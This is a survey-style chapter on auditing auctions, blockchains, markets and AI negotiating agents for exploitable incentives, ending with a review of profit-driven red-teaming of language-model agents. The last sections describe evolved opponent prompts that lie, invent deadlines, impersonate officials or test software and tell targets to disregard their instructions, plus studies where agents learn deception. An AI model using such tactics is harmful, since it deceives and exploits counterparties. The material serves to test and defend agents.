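RegretFormer's measured regret on the same auction rose from 0.00517 with its own search settings to 0.14402 with ALGnet's, a factor of 28. You et al. attribute the increase to ALGnet's smaller step size. Larger steps can jump over a narrow peak. The result with RegretNet's settings supports this explanation, since that search used a thousand starts with the larger step and found a regret of only 0.01059.

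A search with smaller steps does not always find more regret. Of these searches, ALGnet's found the most regret in RegretFormer but the least in the other two auctions, including ALGnet itself. Its 300 tiny steps may not move a report far enough when the slope is gentle. An auditor who picked any one of these searches in advance would have badly underestimated the regret in at least one auction.

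More computing time helps if the step size suits the auction. With 5 bidders and 10 items, a search of ALGnet with 300 starts and 100 steps took 3 hours and found a regret of 0.00015. A search with 1,000 starts and 2,000 steps took 216.9 hours and found 0.00524, about 35 times as much. The 3-hour search is smaller than the one ALGnet normally uses, so the factor of 35 overstates the error in its published figures. The normal search took 9.1 hours and found 0.00261, half as much as the longest search. Most of the improvement came from extra steps. A search with 300 starts and 1,000 steps found 0.00510 in 31.3 hours, and the longest search took 185 hours more to find less than 3% more regret.

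### Searching one item at a time

You et al. reduce the search by letting the bidder lie about only one item at a time. For each item, they try all 1,000 possible bids while keeping the bidder's other bids honest, and record the largest gain. With Q possible bids per item and m items, this takes Q × m evaluations per bidder and profile instead of Qᵐ, so ten items need 10,000 evaluations instead of 10³⁰.

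The largest of these single-item gains is a lower bound on the true regret, because a lie about one item is one of the reports the bidder could have submitted, so the best report overall must earn at least as much. The bound takes little enough computation to use as a check on any other search. With 3 bidders and 10 items, it was 0.00217 for ALGnet, more than the 0.00156 that ALGnet's own search had found. That search had therefore missed lies that change a single number.

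You and colleagues also approximate regret by adding up the gains from lying about each item separately. The sum can be too high or too low. Suppose an auction gives a discount of 3 credits to anyone who bids low on item A or item B. Each lie gains 3 on its own, so the sum is 6, but both lies together gain only 3. If the discount requires low bids on both items, neither lie gains anything on its own, so the sum is zero while the true regret is 3. You and colleagues expect the approximation to be good when an auction is already close to truthful, because the items then interact weakly. For ALGnet with 5 bidders and 10 items, the sum was 0.00550, against 0.00524 from the 216.9-hour search. An auditor can't assume that an unfamiliar mechanism is close to truthful, because the audit is meant to test whether it is.

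The single-item results are most useful as starting points. The guided search starts one climb from the report that combines all the best single-item lies, and one from each single-item lie alone. For ALGnet with ten items, this gives 11 starts. In the auction with 5 bidders, the guided search found a regret of 0.00525 in 1.19 hours, matching the result of the 216.9-hour search in about 1/180 of the time. In auctions with two items, where You and colleagues could check against exhaustive search, the guided search never fell more than 0.00001 short of the exhaustive result.

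Testing RegretFormer required a larger pool of 251 starting points, most of which were either entirely random or random variations on the combined lie or the honest report. With 3 bidders and 10 items, the guided search found a regret of 0.36580, about 71 times what RegretFormer's own search found, so even the earlier figure of 0.14402 was far too low. RegretFormer's revenue of 6.18 had looked much better than RegretNet's 5.54, but both figures are calculated as if everyone bids honestly, and bidders who can gain this much by lying have good reason to lie.

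Poor searches can also reverse the ranking of two mechanisms. In the auction with two bidders and two items, one version of RegretFormer had a measured regret of 0.00004 and RegretNet had 0.00026, so RegretFormer seemed more truthful. Under the guided search, RegretNet stayed at 0.00026 and RegretFormer rose to 0.01831.

However, the guided search has its own settings. You et al. chose the size of the starting pool and the amount of random variation separately for each model. They say they gave RegretFormer a larger pool because it violates truthfulness so badly. An auditor of a new mechanism wouldn't know beforehand how severe its violations are. Always using the larger pool of 251 starts would be safer, but even that may not be enough for a new mechanism.

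### What a failed search leaves open

An auditor can easily verify that a lie is profitable by running the mechanism once with the honest report and once with the false one, then comparing the payoffs. This check works however the auditor found the lie, and whether or not a better one exists. If a search finds no profitable lie, either there is none or the search was too weak to find it, and the result alone doesn't show which. The regret found by a search is therefore a lower bound on the true regret, however long the search runs.

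A common defence is to add starts and steps until the measured regret stops rising. This catches some bad searches, such as the 3-hour run on ALGnet. But regret can also level off because the search can't reach more profitable misreports. On RegretFormer, a search with RegretNet's settings, which allow two million gradient steps per bidder and profile, found less than 3% of the regret that the guided search found. An auditor should at least vary the step size as well as the number of starts and steps, compare the result with the single-item bound, and report the settings next to the regret.

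Mean regret can also be low when regret is high for some profiles. Curry and colleagues found mean regret of around 0.01 in their two-item auctions, but a few profiles had regret of about 0.1. An agent that takes part in thousands of auctions could bid honestly in most of them and lie only when lying is profitable.

### Exact answers for small networks

For some networks, a solver can find the best lie for a given profile and prove that no better one exists. Many networks use units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, which makes the whole network piecewise linear. Curry and colleagues gave the solver such a network as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They had to modify RegretNet first, because some of its parts don't fit this form.

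They found that ordinary gradient search recovered on average only about 60% to 80% of the true regret computed by the exact method, even with at most two items, where searching ought to be easy. The exact method is slow, though. With 2 bidders and 3 items, each profile took an average of 161 seconds. At that rate, checking 10,000 profiles one after another would take nearly 19 days for a single bidder, and the proof for each profile doesn't cover the profiles in between.

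Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, cover every profile at once, but mainly for auctions of a single item. Such an auction is truthful if raising a winning bid never makes it lose and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. The solver looks for any case in which a higher bid makes a winner lose. If it finds one, Guo and colleagues train the network further with a penalty on that case. If violations persist, a repair step raises the price the winner faces until none are left. The loss of revenue appears small. In their main comparison, average revenue was within 0.26% of an upper limit that no truthful auction is expected to reach.

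Guo and colleagues also propose the method as a general auditing tool, in which an auditor trains a small network to imitate an existing mechanism and then verifies the network. In their own results, however, the original allocation rule often broke the condition while the small network that imitated it passed, because the network was too simple to copy the violations. A designer who deploys the network gets a truthful auction, but an auditor can't rely on the network's passing to approve the original rule.

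### Guarantees from samples

Even a perfect search covers only the profiles in the sample. Balcan and colleagues show when a sample is enough for a bidder who doesn't know the rivals' bids and must choose a single misreport that does well on average. In the earlier first-price example, the bidder's best single bid earned 2.5 credits on average. If it could see the rival's bid each time and bid just above it, it would gain 5. Ex-post regret assumes the bidder can see rivals' bids, so it overstates what a bidder can earn when bids are sealed, in this example by a factor of two.

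To estimate the largest gain from misreporting, the auditor lays a grid over the possible true values and the possible reports, calculates the average gain over the samples for each pair, and takes the maximum. The best lie may fall between grid points. Balcan and colleagues give an example with a bidder who values an item at 1 and a grid of bids at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the sampled rival bids are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best possible average gain is 0.3, and the best on the grid is 0.25. If the rival bids all lie between 0.775 and 0.85, a bid just above 0.85 always wins and gains almost 0.15. The best gain on the grid is then zero, because a bid of 0.75 always loses and a bid of 1 wins but leaves no profit.

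The guarantee therefore needs rival values that don't bunch together, which Balcan and colleagues ensure by limiting how concentrated their distribution can be. It also needs independent samples from the real distribution, and values that are independent from one agent to the next. (They drop this last condition for a weaker measure that also averages over the agent's own value.) Finally, the payoffs must not be too complex. They measure complexity with a number d, the pseudo-dimension, which is 2 for a first-price auction of one item. With n bidders and N samples, the part of the error that comes from sampling is at most

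2√((2d/N) ln(eN/d)) + 2√((1/(2N)) ln(2n/δ))

except with probability δ. For three bidders, 10,000 samples and δ = 5%, this comes to about 0.15 on a scale where the item is worth at most 1. A million samples bring it down to about 0.018. The grid adds some error on top. These are worst-case limits and the real error may be much smaller, but they are large next to the regrets of 0.005 that separate one neural auction from another.

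The guarantee stops being useful when there are many items. For a first-price auction on bundles of ℓ items with n bidders, the error bound contains the factor (n + 1)^(2ℓ), which exceeds a trillion for 3 bidders and 10 items. The bound is divided by √N, where N is the number of samples, so a trillion samples would reduce it by a factor of only a million.

Collecting the right samples may be harder than computing the misreport. The method needs the agents' true values and assumes that the other agents report theirs honestly. The logs of a first-price market contain only the lowered bids, so an auditor who relies on them will estimate the gain from lying when rivals also lower their bids, rather than when they bid honestly.

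Dütting et al. also prove a sample guarantee for average ex-post regret, but it assumes that the auditor has found the most profitable misreport in every sampled profile. That assumption failed for RegretFormer. You et al. averaged over 10,000 profiles, and a larger sample would have given much the same wrong answer because the search missed most of the regret within each profile.

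## Learned search for exploits in simulated systems

A search for misreports tests one choice at a time, but some exploits need a long sequence of moves. The early moves may lose money, as with the tiered fee that made self-trading profitable only after an account's hundredth sale. An auditor can look for such sequences by building a simulator of the system and training an agent in it with *reinforcement learning*, which gradually shifts the agent towards actions that earn more.

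### Setting up the search

The auditor first decides what the dishonest participant can see when it acts (the *state*), what it can do, and what counts as its reward. In the tiered-fee market, the state could be the number of sales on each of the operator's accounts. The actions could be doing a real job, self-trading, opening another account or waiting, and the reward would be the change in the operator's credits. The auditor also runs an honest participant in the same simulator as a baseline. If the trained agent reliably earns more, the auditor still has to review its moves, because the agent may only have found a better way to do honest work.

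Technical settings such as the discount factor can hide an exploit. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor η, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. In the tiered-fee market, where self-trades first lose and later gain half a credit each, an endless sequence of them is worth about −13 credits with η = 0.99, so even a perfect learner would avoid it. With η = 0.997, it is worth about +80. A patient operator would make money from the rule whichever value the auditor used, but an auditor who trained with 0.99 would approve the rule.

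### Selfish mining

*SquirRL* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to the rules that reward people for running blockchains. In Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared ledger. A miner with a fraction α of the total computing power finds each block with probability α. It collects a reward only if the block ends up in the longest chain. A miner that follows the protocol publishes each block immediately.

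A *selfish miner* keeps a new block secret and starts work on the next one while the other miners are still trying to extend the old public chain. If it gets two blocks ahead and the others then find one, it publishes both of its blocks. The others switch to the longer chain and abandon the block they just found. The selfish miner sometimes loses its own blocks too, but a large miner wastes more of the others' work than its own.

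Suppose a miner with 40% of the mining power finds 40 of the next 100 blocks, and its withholding wastes 20 of the others' blocks and 4 of its own. The chain grows by 76 blocks, and the selfish miner owns 36 of them, or 47%. Its income falls at first, since it collects 36 rewards in the time it would have collected 40. But every 2,016 blocks, Bitcoin resets the mining difficulty to bring the average back to one block every ten minutes. Once the chain returns to its normal speed, the miner collects 47% of the normal total. At the slower pace, the reset could be about 18 days away, so an auditor who simulated only the first week would see a loss. Hou and colleagues therefore trained mostly on the miner's share of all rewards, which closely tracks its income over longer periods.

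The share of computing power a miner needs to profit from selfish mining depends on which block honest miners build on when the attacker and an honest miner publish at the same moment. *Selfish Mining in Multi-Attacker Scenarios* (Perešíni, Hladký and colleagues, 2026) gives a threshold of about 33% for the original version of the attack if honest miners always build on the honest block in a tie, and about 25% if half of them build on the attacker's.

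In SquirRL, the state for Bitcoin has three parts: the length of the miner's private chain, the length of the public chain, and a marker for whether a tie is possible or already under way. The miner can give up its private chain, publish enough blocks to overtake the public one, publish enough to tie with it, or wait. In the experiments with several attackers, each step earns a miner

(1 − α)x − αy

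where x is the number of blocks it has just been paid for and y is the number the others have. An honest miner receives a fraction α of all blocks, so this comes to zero on average, and any strategy with a positive average beats honest mining.

Hou and colleagues first checked that the method could find known attacks. When half the honest miners followed the attacker in a tie, the trained agent mined honestly if it had less than 25% of the mining power and attacked if it had more. When it attacked, its earnings were within 1% of those from the best possible strategy, which other researchers had already computed exactly. The method also reproduced a known equilibrium between two mining pools that sabotage each other. Each pool sends some of its miners into the other, where they take a share of the income but withhold any complete block they find. The learned strategies came within 0.01 of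 the equilibrium.

Exact methods need a fixed, fully specified environment. Real miners' shares change from hour to hour as others join and leave, so Hou and colleagues replayed about a month of recorded data on total computing power from four cryptocurrencies. On the Bitcoin data, a miner that started with 40% of the power earned 58.5% of the rewards with the learned attack, 56.6% with the attack that is optimal for constant power, and 39.8% by mining honestly. The gap between the two attacks is within the statistical error, so the experiment mainly shows that the learned attack still works when conditions vary.

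### Two rules that fail together

The new attack in the paper combines mining with voting. Ethereum was then planning to add a voting system, Casper FFG, to its blockchain, which still ran on mining. Participants would put down deposits and vote on checkpoints, which are blocks at regular intervals. A checkpoint with more than two thirds of the votes would win, and anyone who had voted for a competing checkpoint would lose part of their deposit.

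The trained agent often won votes by mining two checkpoints in secret. When the honest miners published their checkpoint, the agent published its first one, which split the vote. It waited until the honest checkpoint had slightly less than a third of the votes and then published its second, which made its chain the longer one. Under the rules, voters choose the checkpoint on the longer chain, so everyone who had not yet voted chose the agent's. The honest voters who had voted early lost money for following the rules. The attack raised the agent's share of the voting rewards by up to 30% compared with honest voting.

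Earlier work had proved that honest voting is a Nash equilibrium for anyone with less than a third of the votes, but the proof covered only voters who do not also mine. An auditor who tests two reward rules separately can therefore approve both and miss an exploit that needs the two together. The attack has only historical interest, because Hou and colleagues used a simplified version of the voting rules and Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022.

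### Several attackers at once

A strategy that is best against honest miners may be poor against other attackers. Hou and colleagues had a learning agent compete with a miner that used the optimal single-attacker strategy. The learner earned more than it would have by using the same strategy, so two miners using it are not at a Nash equilibrium. With three learning miners, none did better than honest mining. In the run they show in detail, where each miner had 17.33% of the mining power, one miner lost income when it forced ties more often and soon went back to mining honestly. This agrees with the lack of observed selfish mining in real blockchains, though Hou and colleagues say their results suggest but do not prove that honest mining is an equilibrium.

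Other simulations seem to point the opposite way. Perešíni and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which additional attackers made the attack profitable for smaller miners. Two attackers each needed 21% of the mining power, five needed 15%, and seven needed 12%. All the attackers followed a fixed strategy, so the thresholds show when a group that is already attacking takes more than its fair share from the honest miners, but not whether each member would choose to attack.

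Both results could be right, because a game can have several equilibria. Attacking may be profitable if four others are doing it but lose money if nobody else is. Miners that start out honest and learn in small steps would then never reach the state in which everyone attacks. Hou and colleagues tried to counter this by adding a temporary bonus for withholding and by starting episodes in the middle of an attack, but a different starting point could still lead to a different result. It is also possible that three miners with 17.33% each are too small, since that share lies between the thresholds for two attackers and for five.

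### Attacks that pay somewhere else

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes later extensions of the method to several selfish miners and to blockchains where participants lock up money as *stake* instead of spending computing power. In all of these, the attacker's objective is a bigger share of the block rewards, so the searches will miss an attack that loses rewards but makes money elsewhere.

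In *Your Loss is My Gain*, Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2026) looked for attacks of this kind on Ethereum's staking pools, which combine many users' money and issue them a tradable token in return. Ethereum picks the proposer of each block at random, with chances in proportion to stake. The random number comes from values that earlier proposers contribute with their blocks. The last proposer in a group of 32 can choose between two random draws by publishing its block or staying silent, though it loses the block if it stays silent.

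The gain from this is tiny for an attacker who only wants more blocks. Earlier exact calculations showed that an attacker with 20% of the stake could win at most 20.68% of the blocks, or 20.96% if it also tried to displace other blocks. Yang and colleagues trained an agent to win more blocks, and it recovered the known strategies. They then changed the reward so that the agent profited from a rival pool's losses. An attacker with 20% of the stake could now cut the blocks of another 20% pool by about 8.3%, from 20% of all blocks to roughly 18.3%. The attacker would profit by betting against that pool's token.

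That last step is the weakest part of the argument. Yang and colleagues found that better pool performance went with higher token returns over the next 180 days, with correlations from 0.11 to 0.65 across six pools. But their data cover only 1,000 days, fewer than six separate 180-day periods, and a correlation does not show that sabotage would lower the price. If it did, the attacker would have a better than even chance of a profit on three of the pools in their simulations. Still, changing only the search's reward turned an almost worthless manipulation into a possible threat, so an auditor should try several objectives.

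### Gaming an income tax

In *The AI Economist* (Zheng et al., 2020), simulated agents learned to exploit tax policy. Workers in the simulated economy gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. A separate learning program sets the income tax and tries to balance equality against total output, while the workers learn to maximise their own welfare. Without being programmed to do so, some workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes from one tax period to the next, which lowered their average tax rate.

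Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 100 credits in a period and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 credits in each of two periods pays 80 in total, while one who earns nothing in the first and 200 in the second pays 50. Concentrating income in one period lowers the total tax when the rate on additional income falls as income rises, and increases it when that rate rises. The test for splitting work between accounts uses the same inequality, with accounts in place of periods, so an auditor could have found this exploit with a spreadsheet. The simulation adds evidence that learning agents do find it, even when the tax-setter is learning too.

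Zheng and colleagues reported that the learned tax improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over a standard formula from tax economics. The simulated workers had no actions for hiding income or moving abroad, so the comparison leaves out some of the most familiar ways to avoid tax.

### Building a game from simulations

*Empirical game-theoretic analysis* gives a fuller picture than training several agents together, which shows one outcome they may reach. The auditor starts with a table of a few strategies, simulates every combination and records the average payoffs. The auditor then solves this small game for a Nash equilibrium and trains a new agent to do as well as possible against it. If the new agent does better than the equilibrium strategies, the auditor adds it to the table and repeats the process.

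Suppose two sellers share a daily reward pool similar to LooksRare's, and each either trades honestly or fakes trades all day. The upper-left four numbers in the table are the payoffs, in credits, to the seller whose strategy labels the row, and they come from simulations.

| | Rival is honest | Rival fakes all day | Rival fakes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Fakes all day | 8 | 1 | 3 |
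| Fakes late | 9 | 3 | 4 |

If sellers can only be honest or fake volume all day, the symmetric equilibrium is mixed. Against a rival that is honest with probability p, honesty earns 6p + 2(1 − p) credits and faking earns 8p + 1(1 − p). These are equal at p = 1/3, where each strategy earns about 3.33 credits. The auditor trains an agent against a rival that is honest a third of the time. Suppose the agent learns to wait until the end of the day and fake only as much volume as is still profitable. It earns 9 credits against an honest rival and 3 against one that fakes all day, for an average of 5.

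The auditor runs the missing combinations to complete the table. Faking late earns more than either older strategy whatever the rival does, so both sellers adopt it and earn 4 credits each, although they would each earn 6 if both were honest. From the first table alone, the auditor would have predicted honest trading a third of the time. In the next round, the auditor would train an agent against a rival that fakes late, and the process stops when no new agent earns more than 4 credits.

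Every number in such a table is an average of noisy runs. If the payoff in a single run has a standard deviation of 10 credits, an average over 100 runs has a standard error of 1 credit, as large as the difference between payoffs of 3 and 4 credits. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 credits takes 10,000 runs for each combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of sellers.

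The new agent's gain of about 1.67 credits (5 minus 3.33) is an approximate measure of the first mixture's *exploitability* and, like the regret from any search, a lower bound. Calculating exploitability exactly requires working through every possible state of each player's knowledge at each decision. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used exact exploitability to score new versions of this kind of loop that a language model had helped write, which limited its tests to games with fewer than 350,000 such states. A marketplace with a few dozen accounts and a month of history has far more, so its auditor has to estimate exploitability with a trained opponent.

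### Audits before a rule takes effect

An auditor can repeat the analysis for different versions of a rule. Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman did this in 2006 for a competition in which programs ran simulated computer factories. Contestants had learned to order huge quantities of components on the first day, when components were cheap. The organisers had tried to discourage this with rule changes, including higher storage costs, but had failed. The researchers simulated factories that differed in how much they bought on the first day, estimated the equilibrium at different storage costs, and concluded that no reasonable cost would have stopped the early buying. The organisers could have learned this by running the same analysis before the competition. However, the simulated factories could vary only the size of their first-day orders, so the study could not reveal a new trick that a higher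 storage cost might encourage.

Hron and colleagues proposed a similar audit for recommender systems in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022). In their model, creators choose what to make so as to reach as many users as possible, and the platform's algorithm determines who sees what. Before the platform releases the algorithm, the auditor computes an equilibrium among the creators and checks what kind of content the algorithm encourages. Using data on film ratings and music listening, Hron and colleagues found that the diversity of content depended strongly on *exploration*, the amount of randomness in the algorithm's recommendations.

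A platform that adds randomness to give users more variety could end up with creators whose work is all alike. Suppose half the users like jazz and half like metal. A pure jazz song has a match score of 1 with jazz fans and 0 with metal fans, while a blend of the two scores about 0.71 with everyone. A common rule shows each user a creator with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where a larger τ means more exploration. If three creators all make blends, each gets a third of the views. With τ = 0.1, one of them can raise its share to about 45% by switching to jazz, because nearly all the jazz fans then see its work. With τ = 1, switching cuts its share to about 30%, so everyone keeps making blends. This result assumes that creators know the scores and care only about views. The audit shows what the algorithm rewards at equilibrium, which real creators may take years to reach or may never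 reach.

### Speculators and trend followers

Financial markets can reward manipulation without an explicit bonus, since a trader who can move prices may profit from investors who react to those prices. A 2025 working paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulates AI speculators in such a market. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*, published in October 2026, brought the paper wider notice.

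The speculators know something about an asset's true value. Other investors are trend followers, who buy when the price has been rising. If good news raises the true value from 100 to 110, the speculators buy heavily, the trend followers join in, and the price reaches, for example, 118. The speculators then sell at an average of, say, 114, and the price falls back to 110. They make an extra 4 on each unit at the expense of the trend followers who bought near the top.

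*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) explains why speculators would find it hard to coordinate on creating and exploiting a price bubble. Once the price is well above the true value, each speculator wants to sell before the others, so the plan tends to collapse just as it is about to pay off. If no bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing a speculator who abandoned the plan. When trend following was strong, the trained speculators nevertheless learned to create and exploit bubbles without communicating, by using rules that respond when the price crosses certain thresholds.

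*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) distinguishes two versions of Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of the expected payoff for each action in each state. The reactive version updates its estimates only after seeing results, while the planning version also anticipates how today's trades will change later conditions. The planning speculators pushed up prices and then wound down their positions, whereas the reactive ones traded differently. An auditor who tested only reactive learners could have missed the manipulation.

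Goldstein argues that such experiments should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, since the algorithms don't distinguish a laboratory from a real market. Even if the algorithm behaves identically in both, the market around it will differ. The simulation assumes that trend followers keep following trends, whereas real investors who kept losing money this way might stop. Goldstein also notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so nobody can yet check the result against actual trading. The study shows that learning agents can discover this kind of manipulation when the market allows it, but doesn't estimate how often real markets allow it.

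### How the search can mislead

A learned exploit is only as reliable as the simulator, and simulator errors can be subtle. Security researchers often assume that an attacker sees the honest participants' moves before choosing its own, since more information should give the worst case. Hou and colleagues began with this assumption and got an absurd result with two attackers. A learning miner with 20% of the mining power earned less than an honest miner, even when it copied the honest strategy exactly, because the simulator always made it act a step later.

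Hou and colleagues use a small voting game to show that giving two attackers more information can make one of them worse off. Player A votes 0 or 1 at random, and the attackers, B and C, each vote 0 or 1 too. C earns one credit for each vote on the winning side. If B and C can both see A's vote first, B can always vote the other way, and C earns exactly 2. If neither can see it, B can't do this, so all three agree a quarter of the time and C earns 2.25 on average. In the mining simulator, Hou and colleagues fixed the order of moves by treating the honest miner as a separate player and letting a new block appear only every fourth turn, which gave the attackers time to react.

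Learning was harder in the more realistic simulator, where training with the standard settings produced poor results. Hou and colleagues trained for about two million episodes, made blocks rarer in stages, and raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.997. An auditor who had kept the standard settings might have concluded from the poor results that the rule was safe.

Weak learning can also produce behaviour that looks strategic. In a companion study of collusion, Goldstein and his colleagues found that AI speculators in very noisy markets traded cautiously and made high joint profits. The speculators had stopped trading aggressively after some bad results, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". A better learner might undercut the others, so the profits are weak evidence of what the market's rules reward.

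Giving simulated agents too few actions can also lead to wrong conclusions. Earlier researchers had allowed competing miners only a few strategies and concluded that a partly selfish one was an equilibrium. Hou and colleagues gave miners a wider choice and found that it probably wasn't. They add that they would have wrongly called the best single-attacker strategy an equilibrium if their miners could have chosen only between that and honesty. Their simulator is still limited in the same way, since it allows only four actions. Other researchers had proved that a single attacker needs no others, but the proof doesn't extend to several attackers, who might gain from an action the simulator lacks.

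Auditors can catch some of these failures by planting a known exploit and checking whether the agent finds it, as Hou and colleagues did with selfish mining. The planted exploit should be about as hard to find as the ones the auditor is worried about. An agent that finds the exploit with one attacker and a block on every turn may still fail to find it with three attackers and a block on every fourth turn.

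## Opponents trained for profit against a fixed agent

Even under sound rules, an agent can lose money if a counterparty misleads it. Searching the rules for loopholes won't reveal this weakness, so the auditor has to test the agent itself. The usual test is a list of known attacks, but a real counterparty can keep trying other approaches until one is profitable.

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) automate that process in *Profit is the Red Team* (a red team attacks a system to test it). They keep the agent under test fixed and train its opponent by trial and error, using the opponent's payoff as the only signal.

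### How the search works

The opponent is a language model, and the search changes only its written instructions. The search starts from a plain prompt that explains the game, gives the opponent its private costs and tells it to maximise its own payoff. In each round, the search writes three variants of every prompt in its pool, plays each variant against the target and averages what the opponent earned. The four variants with the highest averages go into the next round. After five rounds and at most 60 variants, the search returns the best opponent left in the pool.

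Nobody reads the transcripts during the search or decides what counts as an attack. The search keeps messages that increase profit, whether they are lies, threats or just hard bargaining. It also doesn't require access to the target's internals, so an auditor or a dishonest seller could run it with an ordinary account.

Choosing the highest of a dozen averages favours variants that scored well by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore evaluated the final opponent in 20 separate games and compared it with the starting opponent in 20 games against the same target. Their procedure, as printed, discards the old prompts after each round, so it can lose a strong opponent if none of its variants does as well. Like a search for misreports, the procedure gives only a lower bound on what an opponent could gain.

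### The four games

Each game lasts at most ten turns. On each turn, a player can send a message, take a formal action such as making an offer, or do both. A player's *surplus* is what it receives minus its cost.

In ultimatum bargaining, the players split 100 units and each has a cost of 30. If they don't agree, both get zero. Any agreement leaves 100 − 60 = 40 units of surplus, so an even split gives each player 20. If the opponent's surplus is above 40, the target's is below zero, and the target would have done better to refuse.

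Bilateral trade also creates 40 units of surplus. The target can rent the opponent a processor that costs the target 40 to provide and is worth 80 to the opponent, so the target loses money at any price below 40. In the provision-point game, two players each value a project at 70 and must together commit at least 100 to fund it. Neither sees the other's commitment, and both get their money back if the total falls short. If the target commits the whole 100 and the opponent commits nothing, the target loses 30 and the opponent gains 70.

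The fourth game is a first-price auction in which both bidders value the item at 30. The target can't lose money by bidding too low, but it can miss a profit. If the opponent wins with a bid of 1, a bid of 2 would have earned the target 28.

### What the opponents gained

GPT-5.2 played the opponent against all six target models. The table gives average surpluses in ultimatum bargaining. The last column shows what the target earned after Wang and colleagues added protective rules to its prompt.

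| Target | Opponent before search | Opponent after search | Target after search | Target with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

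Before the search, the opponents earned about what an even split would give them. The search raised their average surplus by 18.85 units (against GPT-5.2) to 44.50 units (against GPT-OSS-120B). GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 units out of 100 in every game, which left it 25 units worse off than if it had walked away.

For all six targets, the paper's confidence intervals must describe the final surplus, although the caption says they describe the gain. For GPT-OSS-120B, the printed interval runs from 65.0 to 65.0, but the gain was 44.50. An interval for the gain would also have to allow for variation in the games before the search. The direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, since even the smallest gain has a p-value of about 0.006.

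GPT-5.2 had some large losses even though the opponent gained least against it. Every agreement creates 40 units, so if every game ends in agreement, the opponent's and the target's averages after the search should add up to 40. They do for the first five targets, but for GPT-5.2 they add up to 26. If both averages come from the same 20 games, about 13 games ended in agreement (13 × 40/20 = 26), and GPT-5.2 lost about 20 units in each of those. Kimi-K2 seems to have agreed every time but lost only 2.4 units on average. An auditor who looked only at the opponent's gain would rank GPT-5.2 as the hardest target to exploit, although its average loss was more than five times Kimi-K2's.

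The search also raised the opponent's surplus against every target in the other three games. The smallest gain was 6 units, against Qwen3-32B in the auction. In bilateral trade, five of the six targets rented out the processor at a loss on average, and GPT-OSS-120B charged about 20 when its cost was 40. GPT-OSS-120B also paid for the whole project in every provision-point game. In the auction, the opponent usually beat it with a bid of 0 or 1.

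These comparisons measure how much the search improves on ordinary play, not on a list of known attacks, because the opponent before the search was GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt. Wang and colleagues argue that fixed lists can badly understate how exploitable an agent is. This is plausible, but a direct test would run such a list against the same six targets. Each game also used a single set of costs and values, so some of the winning instructions may be tuned to those numbers.

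A search over prompts may understate what a determined opponent could do, because an attacker can also train the model's weights to increase its payoff. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer trained this way against a fixed seller. In a test with a seller that begged for a quick deal, this fairly small buyer model (30 billion parameters) scored about 0.70, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4.

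### Tactics that resemble ordinary bargaining

Wang and colleagues sorted the opponents' messages into groups after the search. Many created false urgency, for example by mentioning a rival offer about to expire. Some invented constraints, such as a strict spending limit or a narrow range of permitted bids. Others made false claims about procedure, such as that an official had already set the terms or that the target would lose points for haggling. In ultimatum bargaining, some messages claimed that the display had swapped the two players' shares, which would make a terrible offer a generous one.

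A filter for known attacks typically looks for suspicious wording, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. It would let through a buyer's false claim that another supplier charges 20 and the offer ends today, because honest buyers write the same thing. Telling them apart would require knowing whether the other supplier exists, and blocking all such claims would also block honest buyers who are in a hurry. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an attack by its result, so a polite message counts if it reliably leaves the target worse off.

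However, the paper reports no test of such a filter, which would probably have caught some of the messages. In all four games, at least one group of messages posed as an official or as the test software, or told the target to disregard its instructions. Wang and colleagues write that the opponents didn't rely mainly on such attacks, but they don't give each group's size or earnings. The groups are also rough, because an algorithm formed them from a two-dimensional map of word use and a language model then named them. Some contain legitimate offers, including equal splits.

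Agents can also drift towards deception without a separate search. *Evolving Deception* (2026) has agents bid for work, learn whether they won and what the client thought, and then revise their strategy for the next round. The basic prompt doesn't mention deception, but according to the paper's subtitle, "deception wins" when agents evolve.

### Other models and richer tasks

Later studies cover more models and tasks, but their opponents follow prepared tactics that nobody selected for profit. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, May 2026) used a language model to generate about 30,000 bargaining tactics inspired by 2,500 Wikipedia articles. One tactic, based on an article about neural networks, had the buyer blame a mathematical fault in its wallet for its low offer. The seller valued its ten coffee beans at $4 each and lost money if it sold them for less.

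Gemini 2.5 Flash made a loss in 0.2% of interactions, GPT-5 in 0.5% and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. When GPT-5 played itself 1,000 times without these tactics, it made no losses. GPT-5.2 seems to have accepted ruinous terms far more often, in about 13 of 20 games, but Wang and colleagues kept only the best of about 60 tactics, while the lower rates are averages over thousands of tactics, most of them probably useless. GPT-5's 0.5% average is consistent with one tactic in 200 working every time, in which case a buyer who found it would always succeed. It is also consistent with every tactic working once in 200 attempts, in which case selecting the best tactic would gain the buyer nothing.

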